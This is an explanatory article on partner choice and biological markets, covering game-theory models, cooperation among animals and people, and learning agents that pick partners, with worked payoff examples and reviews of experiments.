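# Partner choice and biological markets: how choosing whom to deal with sustains cooperation, among organisms, people and AI agents

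## Two ways to keep a partner honest: responding to it or replacing it

Partner choice means selecting, keeping or leaving partners according to what they offer. Evolutionary biologists use it to explain cooperation between unrelated individuals, alongside the older idea that animals return favours and stop helping those who give nothing back. Biologists speak of a biological market when classes of organisms exchange goods or services and can choose among rival partners, as plants and the fungi on their roots do. Economists and psychologists study partner choice in people, and computer scientists have begun to study it in learning programs and AI agents.

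Cooperation here means helping a partner at a loss to oneself, and defection means taking a partner's help without giving any. Helping a relative can make up for the loss by passing on shared genes. Cooperation is also easy to explain when one party can force the other to help. But unrelated organisms often help each other even when neither can force the other. This is puzzling because an individual that takes help and gives none does better than the one that helped it, so natural selection should favour the takers until nobody helps.

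### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, write its payoffs using two positive numbers, b and c, where b is larger. Each entry below is the row player's payoff.

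| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b | 0 |
| Defect | b + c | c |

Here b is the value of a partner's cooperation to the player who receives it, and c is what a player saves by defecting, or not cooperating. Defecting brings b + c instead of b if the partner cooperates, and c instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is better by c either way, so both players defect and get c each, although each would have got b if both had cooperated. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but either cooperator could get 4 by switching to defection. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Animals don't have to reason this through for defection to spread, because in a population where they meet only once, defectors leave more offspring.

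### Partner control

One way to discourage cheating is to have the same two players meet again. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, Trivers (1971) argued that selection can work against a cheater when helping a partner now affects whether the partner helps later. Ten years later, Axelrod and Hamilton modelled this idea as a Prisoner's Dilemma played over many rounds, the form most biologists know. Axelrod had invited scientists to submit strategies for two computer tournaments, and tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

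Suppose that after each round the same pair meets again with probability w. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat, then cooperates again, gains c now. If there is a next round, the partner retaliates and the player receives 0 instead of b. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if c is greater than w times b. The same threshold applies to a player who defects for good. So cooperation holds when w is at least c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the pair needs at least a one in three chance of meeting again.

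Partner control means changing a current partner's behaviour by responding to it, for example by returning defection or by punishing. Tit-for-tat is not strictly an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that selection protects against every rare alternative, because players who always cooperate do just as well among tit-for-tat players, so selection does not remove them. Theorists have since found rules that are stable when players sometimes make mistakes. In *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of such models, Leimar and McNamara (2023) regard the mathematics as a success but doubt whether the repeated game corresponds to much that animals do.

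One reason for doubt is that the pairs in the repeated game are set from outside the model and never change. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, grant that this is reasonable in some cases. The owner of a territory usually cannot choose its neighbours. Two birds raising a brood are in a similar position for the season, and great tit parents do take turns. After a visit, each parent feeds the young about a quarter less often until the other has contributed. But in many other cases an animal that dislikes its partner can go elsewhere, which the repeated game doesn't allow. Players in that game also can't compare their partner with other possible partners, so they choose only between cooperating with this one and not cooperating at all.

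Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, therefore call these "partner control models without outside options". An outside option is what an individual would get by leaving for its best alternative. Hammerstein and Noë use mate choice to show what is missing without one. Nobody, they remark, would lock a peacock and a peahen in a pen to find out why the male has such a long train. The train makes sense only on the display ground, where many males show off to a few very choosy females, so even years of watching the penned pair would not reveal why he has it.

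### How partner choice entered the theory

Biologists have accepted since Darwin that choosy mates shape the traits of the sex they choose from, but they were slow to apply this idea to other kinds of cooperation. Hammerstein and Noë find the delay hard to explain except as an accident of history, with the field focused on altruism from the 1960s and then on cheating. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, points to an early passage in which Trivers says the victim of a subtle cheater can reduce its dealings with the cheater and find new partners to replace it. "In short, he can switch friends," Trivers wrote. The tit-for-tat models that followed did not allow for switching partners.

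In 1982 Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza published one of the early models in which individuals could change partners, though it was still about preventing cheating. Bull and Rice (1991) distinguished partner fidelity from partner choice in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*. They called the tit-for-tat arrangement partner fidelity: the same individuals stay together for an indefinite number of interactions, and one that fails to cooperate suffers for it in later rounds. In partner choice, two individuals may meet only once, but they differ in a way that lets one of them select its partner. Bull and Rice suggested that fig trees drop fruit in which a wasp has laid too many eggs, which works without a second encounter with the same wasp. Later writers would call this kind of response a sanction.

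Noë and Hammerstein extended the idea of partner choice to markets in the 1994 paper and another a year later. They describe two classes of traders, each with something the other wants, such as food, shelter or protection. They exclude force against partners or competitors, so a trader can win a partner only by making a better offer. Traders compare offers from several partners instead of keeping track of one partner's past behavior.

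Their illustration is an invented animal partnership. A snake, the "boa constructor", builds a nest in the desert and guards it. A bird, the "shadowbird", may lay her own eggs there and shade the nest with her tail. Before applying for the place, she grows either a short tail, which uses up the equivalent of one egg, or a long one, which uses up three. A bird that gets the place could otherwise raise six eggs, so she raises five with a short tail or three with a long one. The snake raises two eggs without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one.

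With one snake and one bird, the snake should accept the bird whatever its tail length, since four eggs are better than two. The bird therefore grows a short tail and nets five, even though the snake would have preferred a long tail.

When there are two birds, the snake chooses the one with the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails match. Two short-tailed birds each have an even chance of getting the place. That chance is worth three eggs on average, or two after subtracting what the tail uses up. If only one bird grows a long tail, it is certain to get the place and nets three eggs, while its rival grows a short tail, gets no nest and loses one egg. If both grow long tails, they net nothing on average, but neither can do better by going back to a short one. The birds are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Both grow long tails, and the snake gets six eggs without retaliating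 against either bird.

So the same game that makes cooperation look impossible between two partners can produce it when the players are rivals for a third party. The example is invented and deliberately leaves out cheating, since a bird cannot shorten her tail once she has the place. Noë and Hammerstein thought that systems in which cheating matters little are more common in nature, though they recognized that cheating may already have destroyed most of the others.

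### Are choice and control rivals?

How much cooperation in nature each mechanism supports is disputed, and part of the dispute is about terminology. Almost half a century after Trivers, Hammerstein and Noë find few convincing cases of cooperation that rests on repeated play alone. Later work cast doubt on all the best-known candidates: coalitions among male baboons, blood sharing in vampire bats, grooming in return for support among vervet monkeys, and egg-trading in hermaphrodite fish. They acknowledge that some more promising examples have turned up since. Hammerstein and Noë are judging a competitor to their own theory, but Leimar and McNamara, who treat the question as open, lean the same way.

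Carter, who works on vampire bats, draws a different conclusion from much the same evidence. He thinks reciprocity looks rare because researchers kept narrowing its definition. Trivers had meant something broad. Later researchers looked for almost literal tit-for-tat, with two animals alternating quickly, and some also required evidence that the animal was planning ahead and keeping track of exchanges. Carter himself counts any help that depends on the help received, whether it is enforced by partner control, partner choice or both. Using that definition, he finds good evidence of reciprocity in fungi, plants, fish, birds, rats and primates.

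One of his examples shows how hard it can be to distinguish partner choice from partner control. Pied flycatchers gather to mob an owl that comes near a nest. Krams and colleagues worked with sets of three neighbouring pairs. They put a model owl at the first pair's nest, held the second pair captive so it could not help, and left the third free to join in, which it did. Then they put owls at the second and third nests at the same time. In 30 of 32 trials the first pair flew to the neighbours that had helped. That looks like partner choice, since going to one nest meant not going to the other. In a follow-up, only the second pair had an owl, and the first pair stayed away in 8 of 9 trials. This is partner control by the same birds, since they refused to help even when no other pair needed them.

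Leimar and McNamara question the result. They note that birds which join a mob late run less risk than those that start it, and that the joiners often belong to other species, which makes a system of remembered favours less likely. This explains why a bird might join without expecting a return, but it does less to explain why a pair would favour one neighbour over another. A further experiment varied the distance between nests. The birds always helped neighbours 20 to 24 metres away, whatever those neighbours had done before, presumably because an owl that close threatened their own nest too. They helped neighbours 69 to 84 metres away only if those neighbours had helped them.

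Vampire bats are a less clear case, because supporters of different theories cite them as evidence. Trivers's followers treated the bats' blood sharing as a model of reciprocity. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, observe that such claims are disputed partly because researchers disagree over definitions. Noë (2023), on his web page *Biological Markets*, cites the same article as a sign that the bats may be better described as a market. Leimar and McNamara think help to relatives, partner choice and perhaps some form of reciprocity could all contribute, in a network of relationships that does not much resemble a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

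Researchers can separate the two more cleanly by adding or removing alternative partners. Sabbatini and colleagues did this with capuchin monkeys that could let each other take food. In pairs, where the monkeys had no choice of partner, the food a monkey let its partner take predicted the food it got back. In threes, this link between recent giving and receiving was weaker, and the quality of the monkeys' relationship best predicted sharing. Apparently the monkeys attended to the last few exchanges when they had only one possible partner, and to a longer history when they could choose. In *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, Schino and Aureli treat the reciprocity observed in animal groups as the sum of both processes, and argue that partner choice contributes more in primates.

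In 1994 Noë and Hammerstein wrote that models of partner choice and partner control do not compete, since they apply to different problems. In 2016 they called market theory "an extension rather than an alternative", because a deserted partner suffers much as it would if the other had defected. Noë denies on a web page that the theory is an extension of Trivers's reciprocal altruism, and reports there that Carter places choice and control on a continuum. These statements are not fully consistent. But all sides could probably accept Noë's condition that partner control describes a relationship reasonably well when animals lose a lot by finding and switching partners. An animal that would lose too much by leaving can only respond to how its partner behaves.

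Control and choice are still worth distinguishing. Control depends on what the partner did, and its effects should appear within the next few interactions. Choice can rest on a much longer record, and it makes the terms between two partners depend on who else is available. In the invented example, the snake got two more eggs because a second bird arrived, although no one had cheated.

### The four parts of the mechanism

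For partner choice to sustain cooperation, a chooser must be able to leave or refuse a partner. But a cheater can also leave, and may do so before its victim retaliates, so much depends on the rule for when partners separate. Russell and colleagues study one such rule, Out-for-Tat, which keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. How much a chooser gains by leaving depends on its alternatives, which set the terms of the exchange, as the second bird did for the snake.

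The chooser must also be able to detect quality. A tail is easy to see, but a client fish cannot tell by looking whether a cleaner fish will eat its parasites or bite its skin. Where choosers can tell good partners from bad, the candidates compete to be chosen. What they put into competing may benefit the chooser but harm them, as with the two shadowbirds, which would both have been better off with short tails.

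## What the option to leave does to the gains from defection

Out-for-Tat keeps only cooperating pairs together. A cooperator who meets a defector leaves instead of retaliating, and both move on to new partners.

### Out-for-Tat, round by round

Suppose 100 cooperators and 100 defectors all follow this rule and pair up at random. Payoffs are as in the earlier example, with b = 3 and c = 1, so a cooperator gets 3 when paired with a cooperator and 0 when paired with a defector, while a defector gets 4 and 1. In the first round everyone has about an even chance of meeting a cooperator, so cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 2.5.

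About half the cooperators have now met each other, and they stay together. The other 50 go back to the pool with all 100 defectors, so only one player in three there is a cooperator. That share falls each round as more cooperators pair off.

| Round | Cooperators still looking | Cooperator's chance of a cooperating partner | Defector's chance of a cooperating partner | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
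|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 33 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The chances and payoffs for cooperators include those who have already settled with a partner. Over four rounds, cooperators total 8.15 and defectors 7.85. A defector still gets more from any given partner than a cooperator would, but defectors meet cooperators less and less often. Cooperators do better in any round where their chance of having a cooperating partner exceeds the defectors' chance by more than c/b, which is one third here. The threshold for tit-for-tat was also c/b, but it applied to the chance of meeting the same partner again.

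The example favors cooperators because their pairs never break up. In practice, partners die or move away, and people make mistakes. When a pair breaks up, the cooperators return to the pool, where defectors can meet them. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) cites an earlier model in which only cooperating pairs stay together, and the population settles into a stable mix of cooperators and defectors.

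Cooperators also need time, because they start at a disadvantage. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo concluded in *Leave and let leave* (2014) that the option to leave can sustain a significant amount of cooperation without any other mechanism, provided individuals live long enough.

### How leaving can help a defector

The option to leave helps cheats as well as their victims. Someone who always defects against a tit-for-tat player gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Over four rounds that totals 7, compared with 12 for mutual cooperation. But a defector who can find a new, unsuspecting cooperator every round gets 16. Similarly, a restaurant next to a railway station can serve bad food for years because new customers keep arriving.

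Leimar and McNamara note that in formal models, too, partner switching can make cheating more effective, because a cheat can quickly exploit one partner after another. They point out that better detection of cheats and a disadvantage to switching counteract this.

Suppose each search for a new partner lowers a player's payoff by s. In the worst case, nearly everyone else cooperates, so a defector can meet a new cooperator every round and get b + c − s each time, while a cooperator in a lasting pair gets b. Constant moving is therefore a losing strategy only if s is greater than c, the amount a defector saves each round by defecting. Victims of defection also lose s when they search, and some may put up with a bad partner to avoid that loss. But a cooperator searches only until it finds another cooperator, whereas a defector under Out-for-Tat has to search every round.

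In the table, the defectors fell behind even though searching carried no penalty and nobody could recognize a defector in advance. They fell behind because they returned to a pool made up mostly of other defectors, since settled cooperators were no longer looking for partners. A steady supply of newcomers would have removed this disadvantage. So leaving reduces the gains from defection only if cheats are recognizable, searching carries a heavy penalty, or a dropped partner faces worse prospects than it had before.

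### Why choice needs variation

Russell and colleagues asked when Out-for-Tat leads self-interested learning programs to cooperate. Each agent in their model cooperates with some probability. After a fixed number of rounds, called an episode, it adjusts that probability by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when higher rewards have followed it. New partners always come from the whole population, so the pool does not get worse as cooperators form lasting pairs. This removes one of the advantages cooperators had in the table.

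To derive the result for two rounds, let y be a partner's probability of cooperating and m the average of y across the population.

In the first round, defecting earns c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

An agent that defected in the first round then gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability m. An agent that cooperated keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and otherwise draws a new one. A partner that cooperates with probability y in each round has probability y² of being kept and then cooperating again. Averaged over all possible partners, the chance of a cooperating partner in the second round is the average of y², plus (1 − m) × m. This exceeds m by the average of y² minus m², which is the variance of cooperation rates in the population, written Var. So cooperating in the first round brings an expected gain of b × Var in the second.

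In the second round defecting earns c more again, and no later round remains in which it could cost anything. Overall, then, cooperation gains b × Var and loses 2c, and learning pushes the population towards cooperation if

b × Var > 2c.

Variance matters because a partner's first move is informative only if partners differ. Suppose half the agents cooperate 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. The average is 0.5 and every agent is 0.4 away from it, so Var is 0.4², or 0.16. A partner that has just cooperated comes from the cooperative half nine times out of ten, so it will cooperate again with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a stranger. An agent that cooperates can keep such a partner half the time, and half of the 0.32 difference is 0.16, which equals Var. For cooperation to rise, b must be more than 12.5 times c.

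Now suppose every agent cooperates 50 percent of the time. The average is the same, but Var is zero. A partner that cooperated last time is no more likely to cooperate again than a new partner is, so keeping it has no advantage and partner choice does not promote cooperation.

The variance of a set of probabilities cannot exceed 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Even then the formula requires b > 8c. Russell and colleagues give b > 4c for the two-round case, but this does not follow from their formula. Their appendix shows that, for an episode of H rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is at least (H − 1)(b × Var − c) − c whenever the two-round condition holds. This bound is positive whenever b × Var exceeds c × H/(H − 1). With the largest possible variance, that means b > 8c for two rounds and b > 6c for three, approaching 4c as episodes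 get longer, so the 4c figure seems to belong to long episodes. In the example with rates of 90 and 10 percent, the required b falls from 12.5c for two rounds towards 6.25c. The true requirement for long episodes may be lower still, because the bound includes only the benefit in the round after each act of cooperation, and a good partnership can last longer.

Russell and colleagues also tried three other rules. If agents always stay, or always switch, the population ends up defecting. Always staying fails because agents cannot retaliate. Within an episode, each cooperates with the same probability whatever its partner has done. The model therefore leaves out partner control, and cooperation can only come from who meets whom. The third rule keeps a pair together only if both *defected*, and over two rounds it works exactly as well as Out-for-Tat. Cooperators lose good partners under this rule,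 but defectors stay with bad ones, and the difference between the two is again b × Var.

As agents in this model learn to cooperate, they become more alike, which lowers Var. The push towards cooperation stops when b × Var has fallen to 2c. If learning followed its average course exactly, the population would therefore never reach full cooperation.

Real learning is noisier than that, and the noise helps cooperation emerge. In simulations with 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, Out-for-Tat produced one cluster of agents that cooperated and another that defected. Yet the starting variance in the main simulation was only 0.05, so b × Var was 0.15, below the 0.2 that the formula requires. Russell and colleagues attribute a similar result, in which cooperation emerges among agents that start out identical, to the randomness of learning from small samples. Agents that have different experiences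 come to behave differently, which creates the variation that partner choice needs. A higher learning rate strengthens this effect. The condition therefore predicts the average direction of learning at the start well, but not where a noisy population ends up.

The results differ when agents learn by imitation. In the model of Russell, Nugent and Bara, the more two agents cooperate, the stronger their tie quickly becomes, and agents move towards the strategies of neighbours with higher payoffs. Without randomness, all agents end up with the same strategy, but they cooperate more than agents in a population where all ties are equal. The difference is negligible when b is below about 3c and large above it. Uniformity does no harm here, because agents that only copy each other stop changing strategy once they are all alike. Cooperation can still be stable when agents also explore at random.

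### When choosiness itself can evolve

Out-for-Tat has a fixed standard for how good a partner must be. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (2008), McNamara and colleagues let this standard evolve. Each individual in their model inherits a level of cooperation and a level of choosiness, meaning the least cooperation it will accept from a partner. A pair stays together only if each partner meets the other's minimum, and searching for a new partner lowers an individual's payoff.

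If all individuals give about the same, a choosy one spends effort searching and finds no better partner, so selection lowers choosiness. Once choosiness is low, an individual that gives little no longer loses its partners, and selection then lowers cooperation as well.

If mutation keeps producing individuals that give more or less than average, choosy individuals can gain by searching for more generous partners. Their choosiness puts those that give little at a disadvantage, so cooperation rises, and an individual with higher standards can then do better still. Choosiness and cooperation increase together, but only while variation persists and individuals live long enough for the benefits of a better partner to make up for the time and effort of searching.

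Leimar and McNamara argue more generally that biologists miss real effects when they model a population as if everyone were the same. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where cooperation can evolve if players vary enough in their strategies. Standard theory rules this out because players have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, which leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. The two-round result for learning programs also depends on variation in a game with a fixed end.

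Variation comes from mutation in the evolutionary model and from noisy learning in the other. A population of near-identical AI agents might have little of either. Neither model explains where variation comes from in nature, although animals that differ in age or health presumably differ in what they can offer.

### Learning programs that pick their partners

Programs learned to cooperate through partner choice some years before anyone derived the variance condition. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, used agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring. The payoffs were those in the table above, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each round, every agent picked a partner after seeing only what each of the others had done last. An agent could not refuse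 to play with another that picked it.

When the program paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, on average over 14 runs, because they had not yet learned to select well. By about 2,500 training episodes they had learned to find cooperators, but they used this mainly to exploit them. This was serial exploitation again, and the agents learned it before they learned to cooperate.

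Exploitation began to fall around 5,000 episodes, as agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes. By then, 90 percent of the partners agents picked had cooperated in their previous interaction. After 15,000 episodes, most interactions were cooperative.

This worked with b only three times c, although the two-round condition requires more than eight, because the agents had two advantages. They could see a candidate's last move before choosing it, so they did not have to risk a round to learn how it behaved. They could also retaliate, and most of them ended up playing tit-for-tat. The experiment therefore combined partner choice with partner control, and Anastassacos and colleagues think both were necessary. Retaliating made an agent less likely to be picked, because its latest move was then a defection.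 During the transition, agents that always cooperated earned the most, although they depended on the tit-for-tat players to keep defectors in check.

The result also depended on how often agents tried actions at random. Agents that experimented too little never reached cooperation, even over twice as many episodes, while those that experimented too much went through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end.

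In these experiments the researchers decided when agents would separate. In newer work from 2025 and 2026, cited by Russell and colleagues, programs learn for themselves when to stay with a partner, and they adopt Out-for-Tat to avoid exploitation.

### Experiments in which people can cut ties

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis ran the best-known test with people, reported in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011). Nearly 800 volunteers took part through Amazon's online labour market (Harvard Gazette, 2011). Jordan, Rand and colleagues describe the design in detail in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013).

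Players formed groups of about 20, and the software linked a fifth of all possible pairs at random. In each round a player could either spend 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or do nothing. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they could not punish one by withholding help without also hurting the others. The game continued after each round with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average.

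In some groups the links never changed. In others the software selected 10 or 30 percent of pairs after every round, showed one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that member make or break the link. In still others the software reshuffled the network at random every round.

Cooperation fell over time in the fixed and reshuffled networks, and in those where only 10 percent of pairs came up for change. It stayed high only when 30 percent did. A cooperator linked to a defector loses 50 points a round and can stop the loss by cutting the link, which deprives the defector of 100 points a round. But at 10 percent, any given pair came up about once in ten rounds, twice the length of the average game, so most defectors had little reason to fear losing a particular neighbour.

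Players mostly broke links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that people who had not been cooperating were twice as likely to start after others had shunned them. This suggests that leaving, as well as protecting the person who leaves, can change the behaviour of the person left behind, as partner control does. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the networks, because a player's chance of losing links depended partly on what kind of neighbours they had.

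Jordan and colleagues concluded that in the fluid networks, where 30 percent of pairs came up for rewiring, defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. They suggested that these players wanted to attract new partners, so the behaviour of their current ones mattered less. However, when the researchers pooled all rounds, defectors with more cooperating neighbours were still more likely to start cooperating, in the fluid networks as well as the others.

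Too much freedom to change partners can reduce cooperation. Shirado and colleagues varied how fast links could change in 90 online networks with 1,529 participants, and reported in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) that cooperation did best at an intermediate rate. People kept many ties, including ties to defectors, when links changed too slowly. When links changed too fast, defectors attached themselves to new partners faster than cooperators could drop them, which gave defectors the stream of new victims identified as a risk in the models.

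Being able to move is not enough either. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma while moving around a grid with empty spaces, and found that moving had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges got tired of being cheated. This may be because walking away from one neighbour does not stop another from moving in, whereas cutting a link keeps a particular person out.

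People in the Rand experiment also got free information about what others had done. This matters, as the title of *Know Thy Neighbor: Costly Information Can Hurt Cooperation in Dynamic Networks* indicates, because choosers who must pay for information may do without it.

### Leaving instead of punishing

Punishing a bad partner makes most sense for someone who has to go on dealing with that partner. Someone who can find a better one has less reason to give something up to punish, because the benefits will go mostly to the bad partner's next associate. Barclay and Raihani (2016), in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas*, therefore predicted that punishment would be more common where people cannot escape bad partners. They compared a repeated game in which players could choose partners with one in which they could not. Martin and Cushman (2015) add that where victims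 can easily switch, people who exploit their partners end up isolated and miss out on the benefits of cooperation. Leaving then penalizes exploiters without anyone having to give something up to punish them.

Arai and colleagues (2022) found a pattern that fits this prediction among 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Those who thought people around them had many opportunities to find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This held in both countries, although changing friends and associates is generally easier in the United States.

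The experiment also gave participants a cue about whether they could switch partners in the game itself. They noticed it, but their willingness to reciprocate and punish varied with how easily they thought people could change partners in real life. People seem to bring habits from their own social world into the laboratory, which would explain why behaviour in short experiments does not always fit the announced rules. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs, so something else that varies with them could explain the result.

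### Contracts with no enforcement except non-renewal

Economists study the same problem in employment. An employer often cannot write a contract that specifies how hard someone must work, because no court could check. But the employer can decline to renew the worker's contract. This is a sanction in the biologists' sense, and economists have identified a condition it needs in order to work.

Suppose a worker earns R per period in the job and would earn V outside it, and can save g by slacking once. The employer will notice and end the relationship. If it would otherwise have continued after each period with probability w, it would have lasted w/(1 − w) more periods on average. So slacking does not pay if

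g ≤ (R − V) × w/(1 − w).

With w = 0.8 the worker expects four more periods. If slacking saves 10, the job must be worth at least 2.5 more per period than the alternative to deter the worker. If the job is worth exactly as much as the alternative, the right-hand side is zero and the threat does not deter slacking, however reliably the employer carries it out, because the worker can leave and find another job just as good.

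In 1984, Shapiro and Stiglitz used a version of this argument to explain why employers might pay more than it takes to attract workers, and why some unemployment might persist as a result. In their account, losing a job hurts partly because there is unemployment.

By the same logic, V equals R for any defector that can immediately replace a lost partner with an equally good one. In the table above, the pool of partners got worse, so a defector averaged 1.6 by the fourth round, while a settled cooperator got 3 a round.

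Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested the threat of non-renewal in an experimental market. When no third party enforced contracts, traders formed long-term relationships on their own. They made most of their deals through private offers to a particular partner and shared the gains about equally. Buyers ended the relationship when effort or quality was low, which strongly affected what sellers delivered. Lasting relationships had both high effort and generous pay.

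The buyers' generosity fits the condition above. If a buyer had paid no more than a worker could get elsewhere, the worker would have lost nothing when the buyer left, so sharing the gains also gave the worker a reason to keep the relationship.

*Competition and Relational Contracts* (2004), a follow-up by the same three economists, tested whether the threat worked because workers were easier to replace than jobs. This time there were more employers than workers, so a worker who lost a job could expect other employers to be looking. That should have raised V and weakened the threat, but effort was just as high as before, and the market as a whole performed equally well.

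This does not refute the condition, since R can rise along with V. An employer with few workers to choose from can keep the threat effective by paying more to those it already trusts, while a worker who leaves must start again with a stranger who has no reason yet to be generous. The advantage of staying can therefore come from trust the two partners have built up, which neither can take to the next relationship, rather than from unemployment.

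## How supply and demand set the price of cooperation

Even when nobody cheats, the number of available partners can change the exchange rate in a biological market, which is the amount of one commodity (a good or a service) that a trader gives for another. Female baboons, for instance, like to handle other females' newborns, and usually have to groom the mother before she lets them. Henzi and Barrett found that the more newborns a group of chacma baboons had, the less grooming a mother got for access to hers. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, calls this a baby market.

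Mothers compete with other mothers in this market, and would-be handlers with other handlers. Noë and Hammerstein call the side in short supply the choosing class, because its members will find a partner anyway. Members of the other side, the chosen class, have to outbid each other. Grooming time also depended on rank. When the number of newborns was the same, handlers that ranked below the mother had to groom her for longer than handlers that ranked above her.

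### How a second supplier changes the split

Suppose a chooser and a candidate can produce 10 units of food together. Alone, the chooser would get 2 and the candidate nothing. Each must get at least what it would get alone, its outside option, so the chooser's share can be anything from 2 to 10. Working together gains them 8 units. If they split that gain equally, the chooser gets 6 and the candidate 4, but their outside options don't require an equal split.

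| Who else is available | Chooser's share | First candidate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 to 10 | 0 to 8 |
| A weaker candidate, who would produce 7 with the chooser | 7 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| An equally good candidate | 10 | 0 |
| An equally good candidate and a second, identical chooser | 2 to 10 | 0 to 8 |

The weaker candidate would rather have a little than nothing, so it can offer the chooser almost all of the 7. The first candidate then has to leave the chooser at least that much, and can keep no more than 3. The chooser gains from the weaker candidate without dealing with it. If the two candidates are equally good, they can undercut each other until neither has anything left to give up.

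Adding a second chooser removes this advantage, because both candidates can now find a partner. The range of possible splits is as wide as it was at the start, but both pairs must split their 10 units the same way. If one chooser got 4 and the other 6, their partners would get 6 and 4. The chooser and the candidate who each got 4 could then leave their partners, pair up and take 5 each. Competition can therefore give everyone the same exchange rate without determining what that rate is.

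Noë similarly argues that biologists should be able to predict which way an exchange rate in a real market will move when supply or demand changes, but he finds it hard to imagine how they could predict the rate itself.

### When a surplus of candidates changes nothing

In larger markets, a surplus does not always change the price. Noë and Hammerstein modelled a population in which one class offers something of fixed value, such as a place in a nest, and the other can produce a high- or low-quality commodity in return.

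The snakes and birds from their invented example show how this works. A place in the nest is worth six eggs to a bird, a short tail uses up one egg and a long tail three. Suppose every bird grows a short tail and there are r birds for each snake, with r greater than 1. A bird then has a 1/r chance of a place that nets it five eggs. With a long tail it would be certain of a place but would net only three. Short tails are better as long as 5/r is greater than 3, so birds keep growing them until there are more than five birds for every three snakes. With a smaller surplus, most birds get a place anyway, and the extra certainty is not worth two eggs.

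In general, if a place is worth x and a bird gives up c₁ to produce low quality or c₂ to produce high quality, the threshold is (x − c₁)/(x − c₂) birds per snake. This formula assumes that only birds that find a partner bear the loss from production. If birds without a partner also lose eggs by growing their tails, the threshold in the example is three birds for every two snakes.

All this assumes that choosers can compare several candidates at once. Noë and Hammerstein also considered choosers that meet candidates one at a time and lose an amount s whenever they reject one. If every candidate offers low quality, a chooser that rejects one loses s and then meets another just like it. Choosers therefore accept anything and candidates have no reason to improve, and this can continue however large the surplus of candidates. It can also be stable for choosers to insist on high quality and candidates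 to provide it, but only if candidates are in surplus and s is smaller than the difference in value between high and low quality. Where both outcomes are possible, which one prevails depends on how the population started.

Noë and Hammerstein looked for real cases in which comparing offers is easy. Male scorpionflies offer females dead insects as mating gifts and release a scent to advertise them. Females turn down males with small prey when many males are offering gifts, but accept any prey when few are.

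A high price can also reduce the surplus that caused it. Male bushcrickets give females a nutritious package along with their sperm. The larger the package, the longer a male needs to make the next one, so fewer males are ready to mate at any time. In Mormon crickets the usual mating roles can reverse. At high densities few males can produce a large enough package, and those few choose among the females.

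### The vervet monkeys that could open a box of apples

Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, changed supply experimentally in two groups of wild vervet monkeys in a South African nature reserve. According to *Monkeynomics* (Yong, 2009), the team observed the monkeys for seven months, then gave each group a container with five pieces of apple behind a plastic mesh and trained one low-ranking female to open it. When she touched the lid, a researcher released it by remote control.

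Higher-ranking monkeys could still have taken most of the apples once the box was open. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* reports that the trained females avoided this by refusing to open the box while any higher-ranking monkey was within about ten metres. The higher-ranking monkeys learned one by one to keep their distance, so the trained females controlled the apples in practice, although they could not have defended them.

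The researchers recorded grooming in the hour after she opened the box. Before the experiment she had groomed others more than they groomed her, as low-ranking vervets usually do. Once she could provide apples, this reversed. The team then trained a second low-ranking female to open a second container. The second female then received more grooming relative to what she gave, and the first lost part of her gain. This happened in both groups.

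According to Noë, the first female lost, within a few trials, roughly half of what she had gained. The research funder's press release, *Market value of vervet monkey falls if monoploy is broken* (2009), reported that she was "groomed half as often", which is a different claim. For example, if her grooming balance (minutes received minus minutes given) had risen from minus 10 to plus 30, losing half the gain would leave her at plus 10, a third of the peak.

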